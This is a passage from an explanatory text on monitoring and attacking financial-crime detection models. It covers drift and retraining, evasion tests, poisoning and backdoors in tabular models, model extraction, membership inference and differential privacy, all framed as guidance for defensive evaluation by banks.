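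One Bitcoin data set from 2019 cannot show how quickly a bank's model declines. Researchers have also studied this question less than one might expect. Baptista, who reviewed work published between 2014 and 2024, observes that earlier reviews focused on problems such as rare cases and missing labels rather than concept drift.

TD Bank's experience with Zelle, an American service for payments between individuals, shows how a new product can make a detection method obsolete. TD launched Zelle in April 2017 and later monitored it with scenarios designed for wires. One scenario flagged a personal account only if it received at least $10,000 in five business days. But Zelle payments were limited to $2,500 a day and $10,000 in 30 days, and the bank expected fewer than ten alerts a month. From 2017 to 2023, its customers sent and received about 300 million Zelle payments, worth over $75 billion.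 TD's scenarios were fixed, but a model trained only on wires could make a similar mistake if it had learned to treat small transfers as harmless.

Data drift can be a sign of crime. In a sample of five high-risk countries, TD customers withdrew over $750 million from cash machines, nearly half of it in Colombia, where the bank had no branches. Withdrawals there rose by about 50% a year for four years. A developer who treated that rise as a nuisance and retrained the model on the latest data could have made it treat such withdrawals as normal.

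### When to retrain

The Dutch Banking Association distinguishes three kinds of maintenance. In a periodic refresh, the bank retrains the model on recent data at fixed dates. The association uses "retraining" for the same work when a measured decline in performance or drift triggers it. Redevelopment changes the design, for example by adding features, data sources or a new type of model. It becomes necessary when retraining fails to restore performance, or when criminal methods, the law or the technology change fundamentally. For example, if a model has no feature for instant transfers, retraining it on newer labels will not teach it about them.

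A broken feed should trigger none of the three. The bank should repair the feed and then score the payments that were missed. Retraining before the repair makes the fault's effects permanent. At Metro, few payments from accounts used on their opening day reached the monitoring system, so those accounts could produce few alerts and SARs. A model trained on that history might rate such accounts as low-risk.

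Retraining can also do damage when the data feed works. If the training data run to the end of September and only 30% of September's worthy cases have a verdict, the other 70% are labelled as innocent customers. These may be the bank's only examples of a new method, in which case the retrained model learns to ignore the change that prompted the retraining. Leaving out the last few months avoids this, but the model then starts out trained on older data. The label feedback loop adds to the harm if every new positive example comes from the old model's alerts.

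Dropping old data also has a drawback, because it removes examples of rare crimes. A bank that sees five terrorist financing cases a year has about 25 in five years of data, but only five in the latest year. Training on just the latest year may improve the overall PR-AUC but produce a model that no longer recognises terrorist financing. The Dutch Banking Association says full automation is rarely practical because labels come late and automated retraining cannot guarantee that the model still covers every risk.

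A sensible bank tests a retrained model against the old one before replacing it. It scores the same recent period with both models, using only months old enough for their labels to have arrived, and compares the results for each type of crime. It also sets the threshold again, since a score of 0.50 may not mean the same thing in both models, and keeps the old version ready in case the new one performs poorly.

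Redevelopment has the opposite danger, that a bank stops updating its old system while it waits for the new one, even though the old system needs maintenance until it is switched off. TD began upgrading its monitoring software in late 2016 and suspended all changes to its scenarios during the upgrade. It planned to finish by October 2017 but finished in December 2019. It then decided to look for a replacement, which started to go live in August 2024, and for most of the time in between it added no new scenarios to the old system. According to FinCEN, managers called new scenarios "regrettable spend" unless absolutely required.

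### The monitoring plan

Decisions like these are easier to make well before anything has gone wrong. The Dutch Banking Association recommends a written monitoring plan that names the responsible teams and people and fixes the dates, methods and metrics. The plan also states whether analysts must label extra cases by hand, and how many. The bank in the running example might adopt this one, with invented limits:

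| Check | Limit | Owner | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments sent, accepted and rejected, daily | Any unexplained gap, or over 0.1% rejected | Data team | Reload and score the missing payments |
| Number of alerts, monthly | 10% from the seasonal norm | Model developers | Check the feed, then the mix of customers |
| PSI of features and scores, monthly | 0.1 | Model developers | Find which customers changed, and why |
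| Precision after 90 days, quarterly | Below 10% | Head of investigations | Reread dismissed alerts, then consider retraining |
| Sample from below the threshold, yearly | More missed cases than the bank accepted at launch | Model owner | Decide whether to lower the threshold, retrain or redevelop |

The association also wants banks to track unfairness as a core measure of performance, so they should run the precision check separately for each customer group. The plan should also include complaints, analysts' comments and publications by the financial intelligence unit, since these may be the first sign of a crime that the model has never detected.

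Developers can base the limits on the test data. One method is bootstrapping, which recomputes a measure on many random subsamples to see how much it varies by chance. Another is to divide the test period into months and check how much the measure moved before launch. Tight limits cause more false alarms. If a bank tracks 20 independent measures and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm in any month, at least one will go off in about 64% of months, and staff will soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

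The response to a breach should be planned as carefully as the limit itself. Junior staff at Metro noticed the rejected records and tried to raise the matter in 2017 and 2018. In January 2018 a steering group agreed to review it, but the decision was left out of the final minutes, and the group did not discuss the issue again until April 2019. At TD, executives saw at least four presentations about the gap in coverage between August 2023 and February 2024 without adding controls or telling regulators. A plan can make breaches harder to ignore by requiring a named owner, a deadline and a written decision for each one, and by referring it to someone more senior if the deadline passes. It should also specify who decides whether to review the payments that the model missed, because repairing the system does not check past payments.

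## Customers who shape their behaviour to avoid detection

Evasion occurs when someone changes their inputs to a finished model so that it fails to flag them. Their changes depend on what the model is built to detect, whereas drift happens without anyone trying to defeat the model.

In the drift example, 120 launderers switched to payments that look ordinary. This is concept drift if they switched because a new payment service was more convenient, and evasion if they switched because the bank kept closing the accounts of people who paid in cash. Recall falls by the same amount either way, but the difference matters once the bank retrains its model, because launderers who are trying to avoid detection can respond to the new model too.

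*Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) treats this as a repeated game. The opponent sees which accounts the authorities have frozen and uses the lowest score among them as an estimate of the threshold. No frozen account scores below the true threshold, so the estimate starts too high and improves as freezes accumulate. The opponent then adapts, with a penalty that grows the further it moves from its preferred behaviour. Few real customers could work out their scores, but testers can still use the model to decide what to look for. If behaviour changes soon after a round of account closures, and mostly among customers connected with the closed accounts, evasion is the more likely explanation.

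Ordinary test data are little help in testing how well a system detects customers who adapt to it. Past payments show only how people responded to the system in use at the time, and simulated launderers usually don't adapt. *AMLgentex*, for example, does not model criminals who learn from detection and adjust.

### What the opponent wants, knows, can change and can afford

A test of evasion needs a threat model, which states what the opponent wants, knows and can change, and what losses they will accept. In transaction monitoring, for example, the opponent might want to move €500,000 abroad without causing an alert. They know which features the bank uses but not the model's settings. They control their own transfers but not the age of their account or other customers' payments, and they will lose at most 5% of the money to fees and delays. Without such a statement, "the model withstood the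 attack" could mean only that the tester changed fields the model ignores.

Much of the early research on evasion used images. An attacker could alter any pixel slightly, but the altered picture had to look unchanged to a person. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, point out that this second requirement doesn't apply to card fraud, because people look at only a few suspicious transactions. This makes the attacker's task easier, since a change only has to get past the software.

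Other differences from attacks on image classifiers make evasion harder. An offender cannot edit a date of birth or a credit bureau's records. Many features summarize a history of payments, so changing one payment changes several features at once, including some that the offender cannot see. Someone attacking an image classifier can often try thousands of pictures before using one, but each attempt at card fraud is a real transaction that may get the card blocked. A launderer who alters a transfer to avoid detection must still get the money to its destination.

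*Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) writes the permitted changes to a record x as all records x′ for which

|x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε for every feature j, and x′ is in S.

The number ε limits the size of each change, and the set S contains the records that make financial sense. The formula is convenient, but it treats equal changes to different features as equally hard, whereas a real offender may make one change easily and be ruined by another.

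Researchers often consider only some of the constraints on how an attacker can alter data. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviewed 53 studies of attacks on data in tables. Of these, 33 considered which features an attacker can change, and 38 considered whether each altered record has a valid structure. Only 13 considered both, along with the relations between features.

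### The worst result within a budget

Once the tester has fixed the permitted changes, robust performance is the worst result over all of them. If G is the original data and B(G, Δ) contains every version that the opponent could produce with a budget of Δ changes, then

robust PR-AUC = min PR-AUC(f, G′) over all G′ in B(G, Δ).

The same definition works for recall. The model in the running example catches 600 of 1,000 worthy cases. Suppose that 150 of the 600 have at least one permitted set of changes that would bring the score below the threshold. Robust recall is then 450 / 1,000 = 45%, even if no customer in those 150 cases has tried to avoid detection yet.

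Testers can almost never compute this minimum exactly. An offender with 40 transfers who can redirect up to five of them, each to any of ten other accounts, has more than 65 billion options. Testers instead use a search program, which may miss the option that lowers the model's performance the most. The result is therefore an upper bound on robust performance, and a weak search can make a model seem more robust than it is.

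*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. One of its four data sets contains loans, and the model predicts which borrowers will default. Each record must satisfy the usual repayment formula. A loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has a monthly instalment of $332, so a record with an instalment of $300 is invalid and the lender's system could reject it.

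The researchers first let the search ignore such rules and discarded the invalid records afterwards. In a test set of roughly 27,000 loans, this left an average of only 3.7 valid records that changed the model's prediction. When they corrected the instalment after every step and let the search change only fields that a borrower controls, they found an average of 2,832.3 with the same limit on the size of changes. That count includes predictions that changed in either direction, not only defaulters who escaped detection. But PR-AUC fell from 0.308 to 0.105, which is about the lowest value possible when a fifth of borrowers default, and means that nearly all defaulters ranked below nearly all good borrowers.

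Limits on the attacker mattered more in the online payments data. The search produced 93.7 valid changes of prediction when it repaired invalid records as it ran, but only 4.3 when it was also restricted to the fields a fraudster controls. Under that restriction, the attack lowered PR-AUC from 0.433 to 0.412. The model drew most of its information from fields the fraudster could not change.

How testers handle invalid records can also change which model looks best. In an attack on the online payment data that used only the models' outputs, a neural network scored 0.109 and the decision-tree model XGBoost scored 0.037 when invalid records counted. When the researchers discarded those records, XGBoost did better, scoring 0.548 to the neural network's 0.432. Neither comparison shows which model a bank should prefer, because this attack did not search directly for valid records. Zeng and colleagues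 also acknowledge that their limit on changes is a standard stress test, not a measure of what an attack costs.

### Redirecting transfers in a payment network

For a money launderer trying to avoid detection, the most natural choice is often where to send the money. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this choice can harm the performance of a graph neural network, a model that scores accounts or transfers using the network of payments around them. Each layer of the model combines an account's information with that of the accounts it trades with, so after six layers its score can reflect accounts six payments away. The version tested also keeps repeated payments between the same two accounts separate.

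The attacker in the experiment knows the model's design and settings, the whole payment network and the correct labels. It can change a transfer's recipient, but not the sender, amount or time, and it can't add or remove transfers. The attack budget is the number of transfers the attacker redirects.

The search program gives each transfer a probability of being redirected and each possible new recipient a score. It adjusts these numbers step by step in the direction that harms detection most, and scales the probabilities down whenever their sum exceeds the budget. It then draws several complete networks from the probabilities and keeps the one on which the model does worst.

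The first tests used artificial networks of 8,192 accounts and about 49,000 transfers. The model had to recognise 11 patterns, such as cycles and accounts with many different payers. Average PR-AUC across the patterns fell from 99% without an attack to 80% when the attacker redirected 10% of the transfers. Redirecting the same number of transfers at random lowered PR-AUC less for nearly every pattern.

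The size of the drop varied widely between patterns. PR-AUC fell from almost perfect to below 60% for cycles of five and six accounts, but changed little for some other patterns. Two of the 11 patterns depend on the transfers an account sends, which this attacker can hardly affect, so including them makes the average look better than it should.

Heijmans and colleagues also asked whether a bank could detect the attack using simple statistics. They penalized the search for changing the number of two- and three-account cycles in the network. A light penalty kept these counts much closer to normal and weakened the attack by less than one percentage point. A bank that monitored only those counts would gain little protection.

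In these artificial networks, the attacker could redirect anyone's payments, which no launderer can do. A more realistic test therefore used two sets of the simulated IBM payments, whose test periods contained 1,611 and 802 laundering transfers. The attacker could redirect only these transfers, and only to accounts that send or receive criminal money somewhere in the data.

| | Artificial patterns | IBM payments |
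|---|---|---|
| Transfers the attacker can redirect | Any | Laundering transfers only |
| Possible new recipients | Any account | Criminal accounts only |
| Budget | Share of all transfers | Share of laundering transfers |
| Effect on the undefended model | PR-AUC of 80% at a 10% budget, down from 99% | PR-AUC lower by under 5% for budgets up to 5%, and by up to a fifth for budgets up to 50% |

The IBM figures are relative, so a fall of a fifth would lower a PR-AUC from 0.50 to 0.40. On the first data set, a 5% budget is about 81 transfers. An offender therefore gains little against this model by changing a few transfers, and a good deal more by reorganizing half of them. Redirecting transfers at random did much less harm, so the damage comes mainly from knowing which transfers to move and where.

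The evidence is limited. All the payments are synthetic, the attacker is assumed to know everything, and the IBM results come from one trained model per data set. Repeating the attack three times on the same model doesn't show how much the results would differ after another training run. Results from a second type of network suggest that the choice of model matters a lot. With half of the laundering transfers redirected, that network's PR-AUC fell by about 3% on one data set and 24% on the other.

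The IBM attacker is also stronger than a real one in two ways. It can use every criminal account in the data (6,357 in the first set), as if all the launderers worked together. And because all other transfers stay unchanged, an account may send on money it no longer receives. The test shows that the redirected transfers are harder to detect, but not that the money would still reach the offender's intended destination. In other ways the attacker is weaker than real offenders, who can also change amounts and dates or open new accounts.

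### Manipulated financial statements

A bank that checks or lends to a company often relies on accounts the company prepared itself. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack*, tested how well fraud scores work when a company designs its false accounts to evade them. They built the threat model with two accountants and a lawyer.

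The company wants higher earnings per share, to attract investors, and a lower M-score, a widely used measure of the risk that a company has manipulated its earnings. The M-score is a weighted sum of eight ratios, such as this year's sales divided by last year's, and a value above −1.78 suggests manipulation. The two aims conflict because inflating earnings usually raises the score.

The company cannot enter arbitrary numbers, because accounts must balance. If it reports more long-term debt, total liabilities must rise by the same amount. The researchers allowed only types of misstatement that occur in real fraud. They limited the change in each basic item to between 5% and 40%, although real cases have involved changes of over 70%. They applied the method to 979 annual reports from 402 companies with confirmed fraud.

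| Largest change to any item | Reports where both aims succeeded | Average change in M-score | Average change in earnings per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% | −9% | +33% |
| 10% | 61% | −12% | +43% |
| 20% | 66% | −14% | +52% |
| 40% | 64% | −16% | +58% |

The percentages in the last two columns show each change divided by the average size of the old and new values. On this scale, tripled earnings count as a rise of 100%, and any change from a loss to a profit counts as 200%. The researchers' headline claim that companies could often inflate earnings by 100–200% uses the same scale. "Success" is a generous term, since it includes any fall in the M-score, even if the score stays above −1.78.

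The comparison between search methods may be the most useful result for testers. A standard search that averaged the two aims succeeded in only 2% to 4% of reports, while the new method, which focuses at each step on whichever aim is doing worse, reached 66%. A tester who had tried only the standard search would have thought the M-score nearly safe. The new method's success rate drops slightly when the limit rises from 20% to 40%, even though every change allowed at 20% is still allowed at 40%, so it also misses some solutions.

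The researchers then scored the altered accounts with a second fraud measure that the search had not used. Depending on the limit, between 27% and 37% of the reports ended up with higher earnings and lower fraud scores on both measures. A second score that the company doesn't expect therefore helps, but not reliably. Raff and colleagues stress that none of this gets a company past an audit. A bank that asks for audited accounts has a check that the experiment did not test.

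### An attacker who learns from refusals

The company in that study knows the formula it wants to defeat. The fraudster in the study by Lunghi and colleagues has stolen card details but doesn't know the model's settings or the cardholder's payment history, and learns only whether each payment goes through.

A transaction has features that fraudsters control, such as the amount, features they know but cannot change, and features they cannot see. A reinforcement-learning program, which learns by trial and reward, chooses values for the first group. It receives a reward of one when the payment goes through and zero when the system blocks it. Because the program has a limited number of attempts, it has to balance trying new values against repeating ones that have worked.

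On simulated card payments, the researchers attacked a random forest and a neural network, each combined with a rule that rejected extreme values. Both models caught about four in five ordinary frauds. The table shows the average success rate over all attempts so far when the fraudster controlled only the payment's own features and could not see the history of the card or the payment terminal:

| Attempts | Random forest | Neural network |
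|---|---|---|
| 300 | 24% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 25% | 93% |
| 4,000 | 28% | 97% |

Two models with nearly the same recall on past fraud can therefore differ enormously in how well they detect fraudsters who adapt to them. The random forest was still vulnerable when the fraudster could set every feature, and the success rate against it reached 75% after 4,000 attempts. On real European card payments from 2013, the success rate against it ranged from 64% to 91%, depending on how many features the fraudster could set or see. Those data contain only anonymized combinations of the original features, and the researchers chose at random which ones the fraudster controlled, so the range is weak evidence of how vulnerable an actual payment system would be.

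The experiment is also easier than real fraud because the model never changes during the attack and feedback is immediate. Few criminals could make 4,000 attempts before someone intervened. Lunghi and colleagues state that the method poses no immediate threat to real systems. It would probably work even less well against laundering detection, because banks file their reports in secret and most launderers get no clear signal to learn from.

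### Adversarial training

The most common defence is to include attacks in the training. Developers take a batch of past cases and search for the permitted changes that make the current model do worst on them. The altered cases keep their labels, since a redirected laundering transfer is still laundering. The training program adjusts the model to score the altered cases correctly and moves on to the next batch. It has to search again each time, because the changes that fooled the old settings may not fool the new ones. In symbols, training looks for the settings θ that solve

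min over θ of [max error(θ, G′) over all G′ in B(G, Δ)].

On the artificial patterns, Heijmans and colleagues found that training against attacks raised PR-AUC under a 10% attack from 80% to about 88%, recovering less than half of the loss. PR-AUC without an attack stayed near 99%. Training against very small attacks, with 0.5% of transfers redirected, worked almost as well as training against large ones.

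On the IBM data, they trained the model against attacks on 20% of the laundering transfers. Even when the attacker redirected 50%, PR-AUC fell only about as much as for the undefended model under random redirection. The size of the training attack mattered more on this data. On one data set, a model trained against attacks on 10% of the transfers did worse than the one trained at 20% at every attack budget, and it kept losing performance as the budget grew beyond 10%.

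Training a model against an attacker takes more computing time, because every round includes a new search. It can also reduce performance on ordinary data. With realistic limits on the attacker, PR-AUC without an attack changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, and for some models it rose. When the researchers let the attacker redirect any customer's transfers, training against it lowered PR-AUC without an attack by 2.0 to 6.5 points. On two of the four data sets in that test, the defended model did worse than the undefended one until the attacker redirected more than 2% of all transfers. A bank that trains its model against an unrealistically powerful attacker may therefore catch fewer real launderers.

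Zeng and colleagues report gains on all three of their data sets with realistic rules. On the loan data, PR-AUC under attack rose from 0.105 to 0.316, about what the undefended model scored without an attack. On simulated card payments, it rose from 0.501 to 0.577. A simpler defence, which pulls extreme values back into the normal range before scoring, lowered the card-payment figure to 0.326.

These gains apply to the attack used in training. Suppose a launderer's recipients and amounts each add 0.40 to a score, for a total of 0.80, and the model raises an alert at 0.65. Changing either one halves its contribution, so the score falls to 0.60 and the model misses the case. After training against redirected transfers, the model relies less on recipients, which now add 0.20, and more on amounts, which add 0.60. Redirecting transfers then lowers the score only to 0.70, which still causes an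 alert. But changing the amounts lowers it to 0.50, further below the threshold than before. Heijmans and colleagues warn that a model trained only against redirected transfers may remain vulnerable to changes in amounts or dates, and vice versa. They have not yet tested a combination.

Lunghi and colleagues are working on a different defence, which trains the model to rely first on features that the attacker cannot control or see. Their results on online payments suggest this could help. However, a feature of this kind can also be a shortcut. For example, training for robustness could make a model rely more on the branch code, and no evasion test would reveal the problem. Developers should repeat the tests for shortcuts after any such training.

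### How much the attacker should know

Critics of full-knowledge tests say that they assume an unrealistic attacker, because a launderer has no copy of the bank's model, let alone the payments of all its other customers. Lunghi and colleagues accept the usual security principle that secrets leak, but argue that stealing such detailed information is too laborious to support large-scale fraud. They assume that attackers may know how a system works in general but not its current settings, which change with each retraining.

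Heijmans and colleagues concede that real opponents may lack this knowledge and control. But they argue that the worst case gives a conservative estimate, because an opponent who knows less can do no more damage with the same permitted changes. The logic is sound, and assuming the worst case means the tester does not have to guess what has leaked. A bank also cannot rule out that an employee or supplier will pass on details of the model.

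But the estimate is conservative only in what it assumes the attacker knows. Actual losses could be larger than the measured ones if the search program misses the worst changes or if real offenders can do things the test forbids. The first problem arose in the accounting study, where a standard search found almost none of the successful changes. The second applies to the redirected transfers, where the attacker could not change amounts or dates.

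A good first test gives the attacker full knowledge of the model, provided the permitted changes are realistic and the tester tries more than one search method. If the model withstands this test, the bank has little reason to repeat the same changes with a less informed attacker. If it fails, a second test with limited knowledge helps the bank judge how urgent the problem is. If only an insider could defeat the model, the bank needs tighter control over who can see it, but if an outsider can defeat it after a few dozen attempts, the bank needs to repair it before relying on it.

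Banks would have to run these tests on their own data. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, notes that researchers have checked many defences only on simplified benchmarks. Unlike those benchmarks, a bank's closed cases also let investigators estimate how much each change would add to an offender's fees, delays and risk of losing the money.

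## Attacks on training data, model files and confidential records

A launderer who redirects transfers doesn't change the bank's model. Other attackers corrupt the data the model learns from, tamper with its file, copy it, or use it to find out whom the bank has reported. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks on predictive models by the harm they do. Integrity attacks make a model give wrong answers that suit the attacker. Privacy attacks, which security staff usually call attacks on confidentiality, expose the training data or the model itself. Availability attacks keep people from using the system.

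The taxonomy also lists what an attacker might control: the training data, the labels, the inputs to a finished model, the model's settings, or its source code. Some attackers can only send the model queries. A bank can restrict some of this access, for example by limiting who can change labels or query the model.

### Poisoning and backdoors

In a poisoning attack, an attacker corrupts the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing. General poisoning makes the model worse on every kind of case. Vassilev and colleagues count it as an attack on availability because it can make a model useless, and note that ordinary performance measures usually reveal it. Targeted poisoning changes the outcome for a few chosen cases, so those measures may barely change.

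The share of altered data is therefore a poor guide to the harm. Over five years, the bank in the running example produces 25,000 alerts, of which 25 concern terrorist financing. A corrupt analyst who dismissed 15 of those 25 would alter 0.06% of the labels but 60% of the terrorist-financing examples. Even if the next model missed all five terrorist-financing cases each year, overall recall would fall only from 60% to 59.5%.

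A backdoor is a hidden trigger that changes the model's output. If T(x) is the record x with the trigger added, a perfect backdoor in a monitoring model gives

f(T(x)) = no alert, for every x,

and leaves f(x) almost unchanged for records without the trigger. *CatBack* (2025), a paper on backdoors in models for tabular data, lists three ways to plant one: by adding poisoned records to the training data, by altering the training code, or by editing the finished model. The bank's backdoored model would still find 600 of the 1,000 worthy cases at a precision of 12%, because no record in the test data carries the trigger. Ordinary testing would pass it.

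*Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023) tested triggers made of one, two or three features, some with values outside the range of the training data. A bank that rejects values outside that range would stop those triggers, but not ones made from ordinary values. Identity checks that use face recognition are also vulnerable to ordinary-looking triggers. Vassilev and colleagues describe an experiment in which Wenger and colleagues poisoned face recognition systems so that sunglasses or earrings acted as the trigger.

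### How corrupt data reach a compliance model

Customers supply most of the training data by making payments. Ventura's master's thesis, *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2022), explains how fraudsters can exploit this. If a fraudulent payment passes as legitimate, it joins the next training set as an example of a legitimate payment, so a successful evasion also poisons the model. The ordinary label feedback loop works the same way, but here an attacker causes it deliberately.

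Analysts supply the labels, so a bribed analyst can corrupt them without technical skill by closing a case with a false explanation. Anyone who can edit the case database could change many more labels at once, though this leaves more traces.

Vendors may supply a bank with lists, features, software or a finished model. The bank cannot see how the vendor trained the model, and inspecting the source code may not help much. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack that manipulates only the random numbers used in training to lower precision or recall for chosen classes. They call protection against this kind of supply-chain poisoning a critical open problem.

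Banks can also train a model jointly without sharing customer records, a method called federated learning. Each bank trains the model on its own data and sends only the changes in the model's parameters to a central server, which combines them. Zeng and colleagues explain in their survey of attacks on financial AI that privacy rules bar the server from inspecting the data behind an update, so it can check only the numbers in the update itself.

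Suppose ten banks jointly train a model, and a server averages their updates to one parameter. Nine banks send +0.10, and the tenth, which an attacker controls, sends −2.00. The average is −0.11, so the attacker has reversed the direction of the change. Using the median instead gives +0.10 and removes the attacker's influence. But the median would also exclude an unusual update from an honest bank that alone has seen a new type of crime. Vassilev and colleagues also warn that attackers can bypass most such defences by keeping their updates within the normal range.

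A backdoor that compromised banks plant in a joint model usually fades if those banks stop contributing regularly, although attackers can make it last longer by planting it in settings the model rarely uses. To degrade the whole model rather than plant a backdoor, attackers usually need to control many participants.

### What the poisoning experiments found

Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023), in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, tested poisoning on several fraud detectors using two real bank data sets. Their attack generates fraudulent payments within the constraints of the banking domain, and it worked even when the attacker knew very little about the system. They also trained detectors, before an attack began, to recognise evasive payments. In the best case, this reduced the stolen money by 100%. The study is useful evidence that customers can poison a fraud model, but launderers would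 get less feedback to learn from than fraudsters do, as with evasion.

Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) report a much more alarming result in *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, but it should carry little weight. They trained a random forest on a million insurance claims and flipped 5% of the labels. Recall fell from 88% to 47% and precision from 79% to 38%. Zeng and colleagues repeat the recall figures in their survey without questioning them.

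Kure and colleagues' figures are inconsistent. The poisoned model's precision, recall and false-alarm rate of 2.8% imply that about 3.5% of the claims were fraudulent, so its accuracy should have been about 95%, not the reported 74.5%. They also say in the abstract that the defences restored 15–20% of accuracy on average, but the results section contains no test of a defence.

It is also unclear which labels they flipped. One passage mentions 5% of the fraud labels, and another mentions 5% of the fraud and non-fraud labels. If 2% of a million claims are fraudulent, the first version labels 1,000 fraudulent claims as honest. The second also labels 49,000 honest claims as fraud, so only 28% of the claims labelled as fraud are fraudulent. Testers who run such an experiment should report flips from fraud to non-fraud separately from flips the other way.

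The choice of records matters as much as their number. Zeng and colleagues describe a test by Gallagher and colleagues on models that predict market prices. The attackers ranked the training examples by their effect on trading profit and swapped the labels of 10% of them, which increased losses by more than 130%. The same survey describes an experiment by Zhan and colleagues, who added a few malicious examples each time a model was updated:

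| Update | Misclassification rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.21% |
| 10 | 0.73% |
| 15 | 30% |

This was a small synthetic problem with two features, so the results don't show how fast a bank's model would fail. But a bank that compared each new version only with the previous one would have seen little wrong for ten updates. A bank should also compare each version with an old one it trusts, on the same fixed set of cases.

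Many defences remove training records that look unlike the rest or whose labels disagree with those of similar records. In compliance data, these are often the most valuable records. A terrorist financing case that resembles ordinary customers' records looks just like a labelling error, so automatic cleaning could delete cases an attacker would want removed. The program should pass such records to an analyst instead of deleting them.

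Another defence splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and combines their outputs by majority vote. Suppose 15 of 21 models vote to raise an alert. A poisoned record affects only the model trained on its part, so an attacker who adds four records can change at most four votes. At least 11 votes for the alert are guaranteed to remain, which is still a majority. However, splitting the bank's 420 labelled cases among 21 models would leave only 20 to train each one. The defence is therefore better suited to card fraud, where labels are plentiful, than to money laundering.

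### Copying a model or exposing its records

Model extraction means copying a model by sending it queries and studying the answers. A score that is a weighted sum of ten features plus a constant has 11 unknowns, so the exact scores from 11 suitable queries would reveal it completely. Complex models are much harder to copy, and attackers can generally only approximate their behavior. An approximate copy may still be enough for a launderer to test ways to evade detection without alerting the bank.

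Customers don't see the model's scores, so they are badly placed to extract information by querying it. Staff, vendors and other banks on a shared service may be much better placed. Showing them only "alert" or "no alert", instead of a score such as 0.9713, makes each query less informative.

Membership inference means learning whether a particular record was in the training data. A model often fits the records it has seen better than new ones, so an unusually confident and correct score suggests that it has seen the record. The tester tries the attack on records that were in the training data and on similar records that were not, and computes

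membership advantage = true-positive rate − false-positive rate.

In an invented test with 1,000 training records and 1,000 other records, attack A labels 620 of the training records and 480 of the others as training data. Its advantage is 0.62 − 0.48 = 0.14. Attack B flags only 60 of the training records and one of the others, for an advantage of 0.06 − 0.001 = 0.059. By this measure, attack A is more than twice as good.

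But attack B is more dangerous. Suppose the model closes alerts and learned from 5,000 customers who had drawn one, out of the bank's 1,000,000. If the same rates hold for all customers:

| | Customers named | Really in the training data | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 5,000 | 25 | 0.5% |
| Attack A | 480,700 | 3,100 | 0.6% |
| Attack B | 1,295 | 300 | 23% |

Attack A is almost useless, while attack B correctly identifies 300 customers, nearly a quarter of those it flags. Testers should therefore report both an attack's advantage and the number of members it finds at a very low false-positive rate.

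Membership in the training data also reveals different things for different models. If a bank trains on all its customers, membership shows only that someone banks there. The sensitive information is the label, which an attacker who knows the rest of the customer's record may try to infer. If the bank trains on old alerts, membership shows that the customer once raised suspicion. If it trains a separate model on reported customers, membership reveals that the customer was reported.

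Reconstruction attacks recover the contents of records. Some methods produce only a typical member of a class, while others recover actual training records under strong assumptions, such as that the attacker already knows every other record. Simple statistics can also reveal confidential information. If a branch dashboard shows 14 customers with SARs on Monday and 13 on Tuesday, and only one customer closed an account in between, anyone with access to the dashboard can infer that the bank had reported that customer.

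Such leaks matter more here than in most uses of machine learning because even the existence of a SAR must legally be kept secret. A yes-or-no answer about whether a person is named in one can do harm without further details. A launderer who learns of a SAR can move the money before the police act, and an innocent customer can suffer if an employer or business partner treats the suspicion as proof.

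A model's ordinary output can also reveal the existence of a SAR without any attack. If the model uses earlier reports as a feature, as Jullum and colleagues' model did, and displays "previous reports" among its main reasons, everyone who sees the explanation learns of the SAR. Joint training doesn't remove the risk. Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers may still extract training data from a finished model even if its developers kept the data confidential during training.

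### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence the result of training. Let D and D′ be two data sets that differ in a single record, M the training program, and S any set of models it might produce. The program is ε-differentially private if

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) is in S).

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The definition also limits the membership advantage of every possible attack, including ones nobody has invented:

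membership advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1).

With ε = 0.1, no attack can have an advantage above 5%. The limit rises to 46% with ε = 1 and to 99% with ε = 5, which guarantees almost nothing. Organisations still choose large values to keep their results useful. Vassilev and colleagues note that the 2020 US Census used 19.61. They recommend measuring actual leakage as well, since it can be far below the theoretical limit. One way is to plant artificial records in the training data and check whether anyone can detect them in the finished model.

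A bank must also decide what counts as one record. If ε is 0.1 for a single payment, a customer with 40 payments is protected only at ε = 4, where the limit on an attacker's advantage is 96%. SAR secrecy concerns customers, so the bank should treat everything it holds on a customer as one record.

The usual method of training a model with differential privacy caps each record's influence on every step and then adds random noise. Suppose each case can move a model setting by at most one unit and the noise has a standard deviation of 20. The 400 labelled cash cases can together move the setting by up to 400 units, 20 times the noise. Five terrorist financing cases can move it by only five units, which the noise will usually hide. Differential privacy therefore tends to reduce detection most where examples are scarcest.

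Better engineering can reduce the accuracy lost to differential privacy but probably not eliminate the loss. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result by Feldman that a model has to memorise some training labels to come close to the lowest possible error, and attackers try to recover memorised labels. A bank should train the model with and without differential privacy and compare recall for each crime. If only a few trusted employees can query the model, strict access control may protect SARs with less loss of accuracy. The case for differential privacy is stronger when the model leaves the bank, as in joint training.

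Differential privacy also offers some protection against poisoning, since a few corrupt records can't change the model much. It doesn't guarantee protection against model extraction, because it protects the training data and not the model.

### Alert floods and vendor outages

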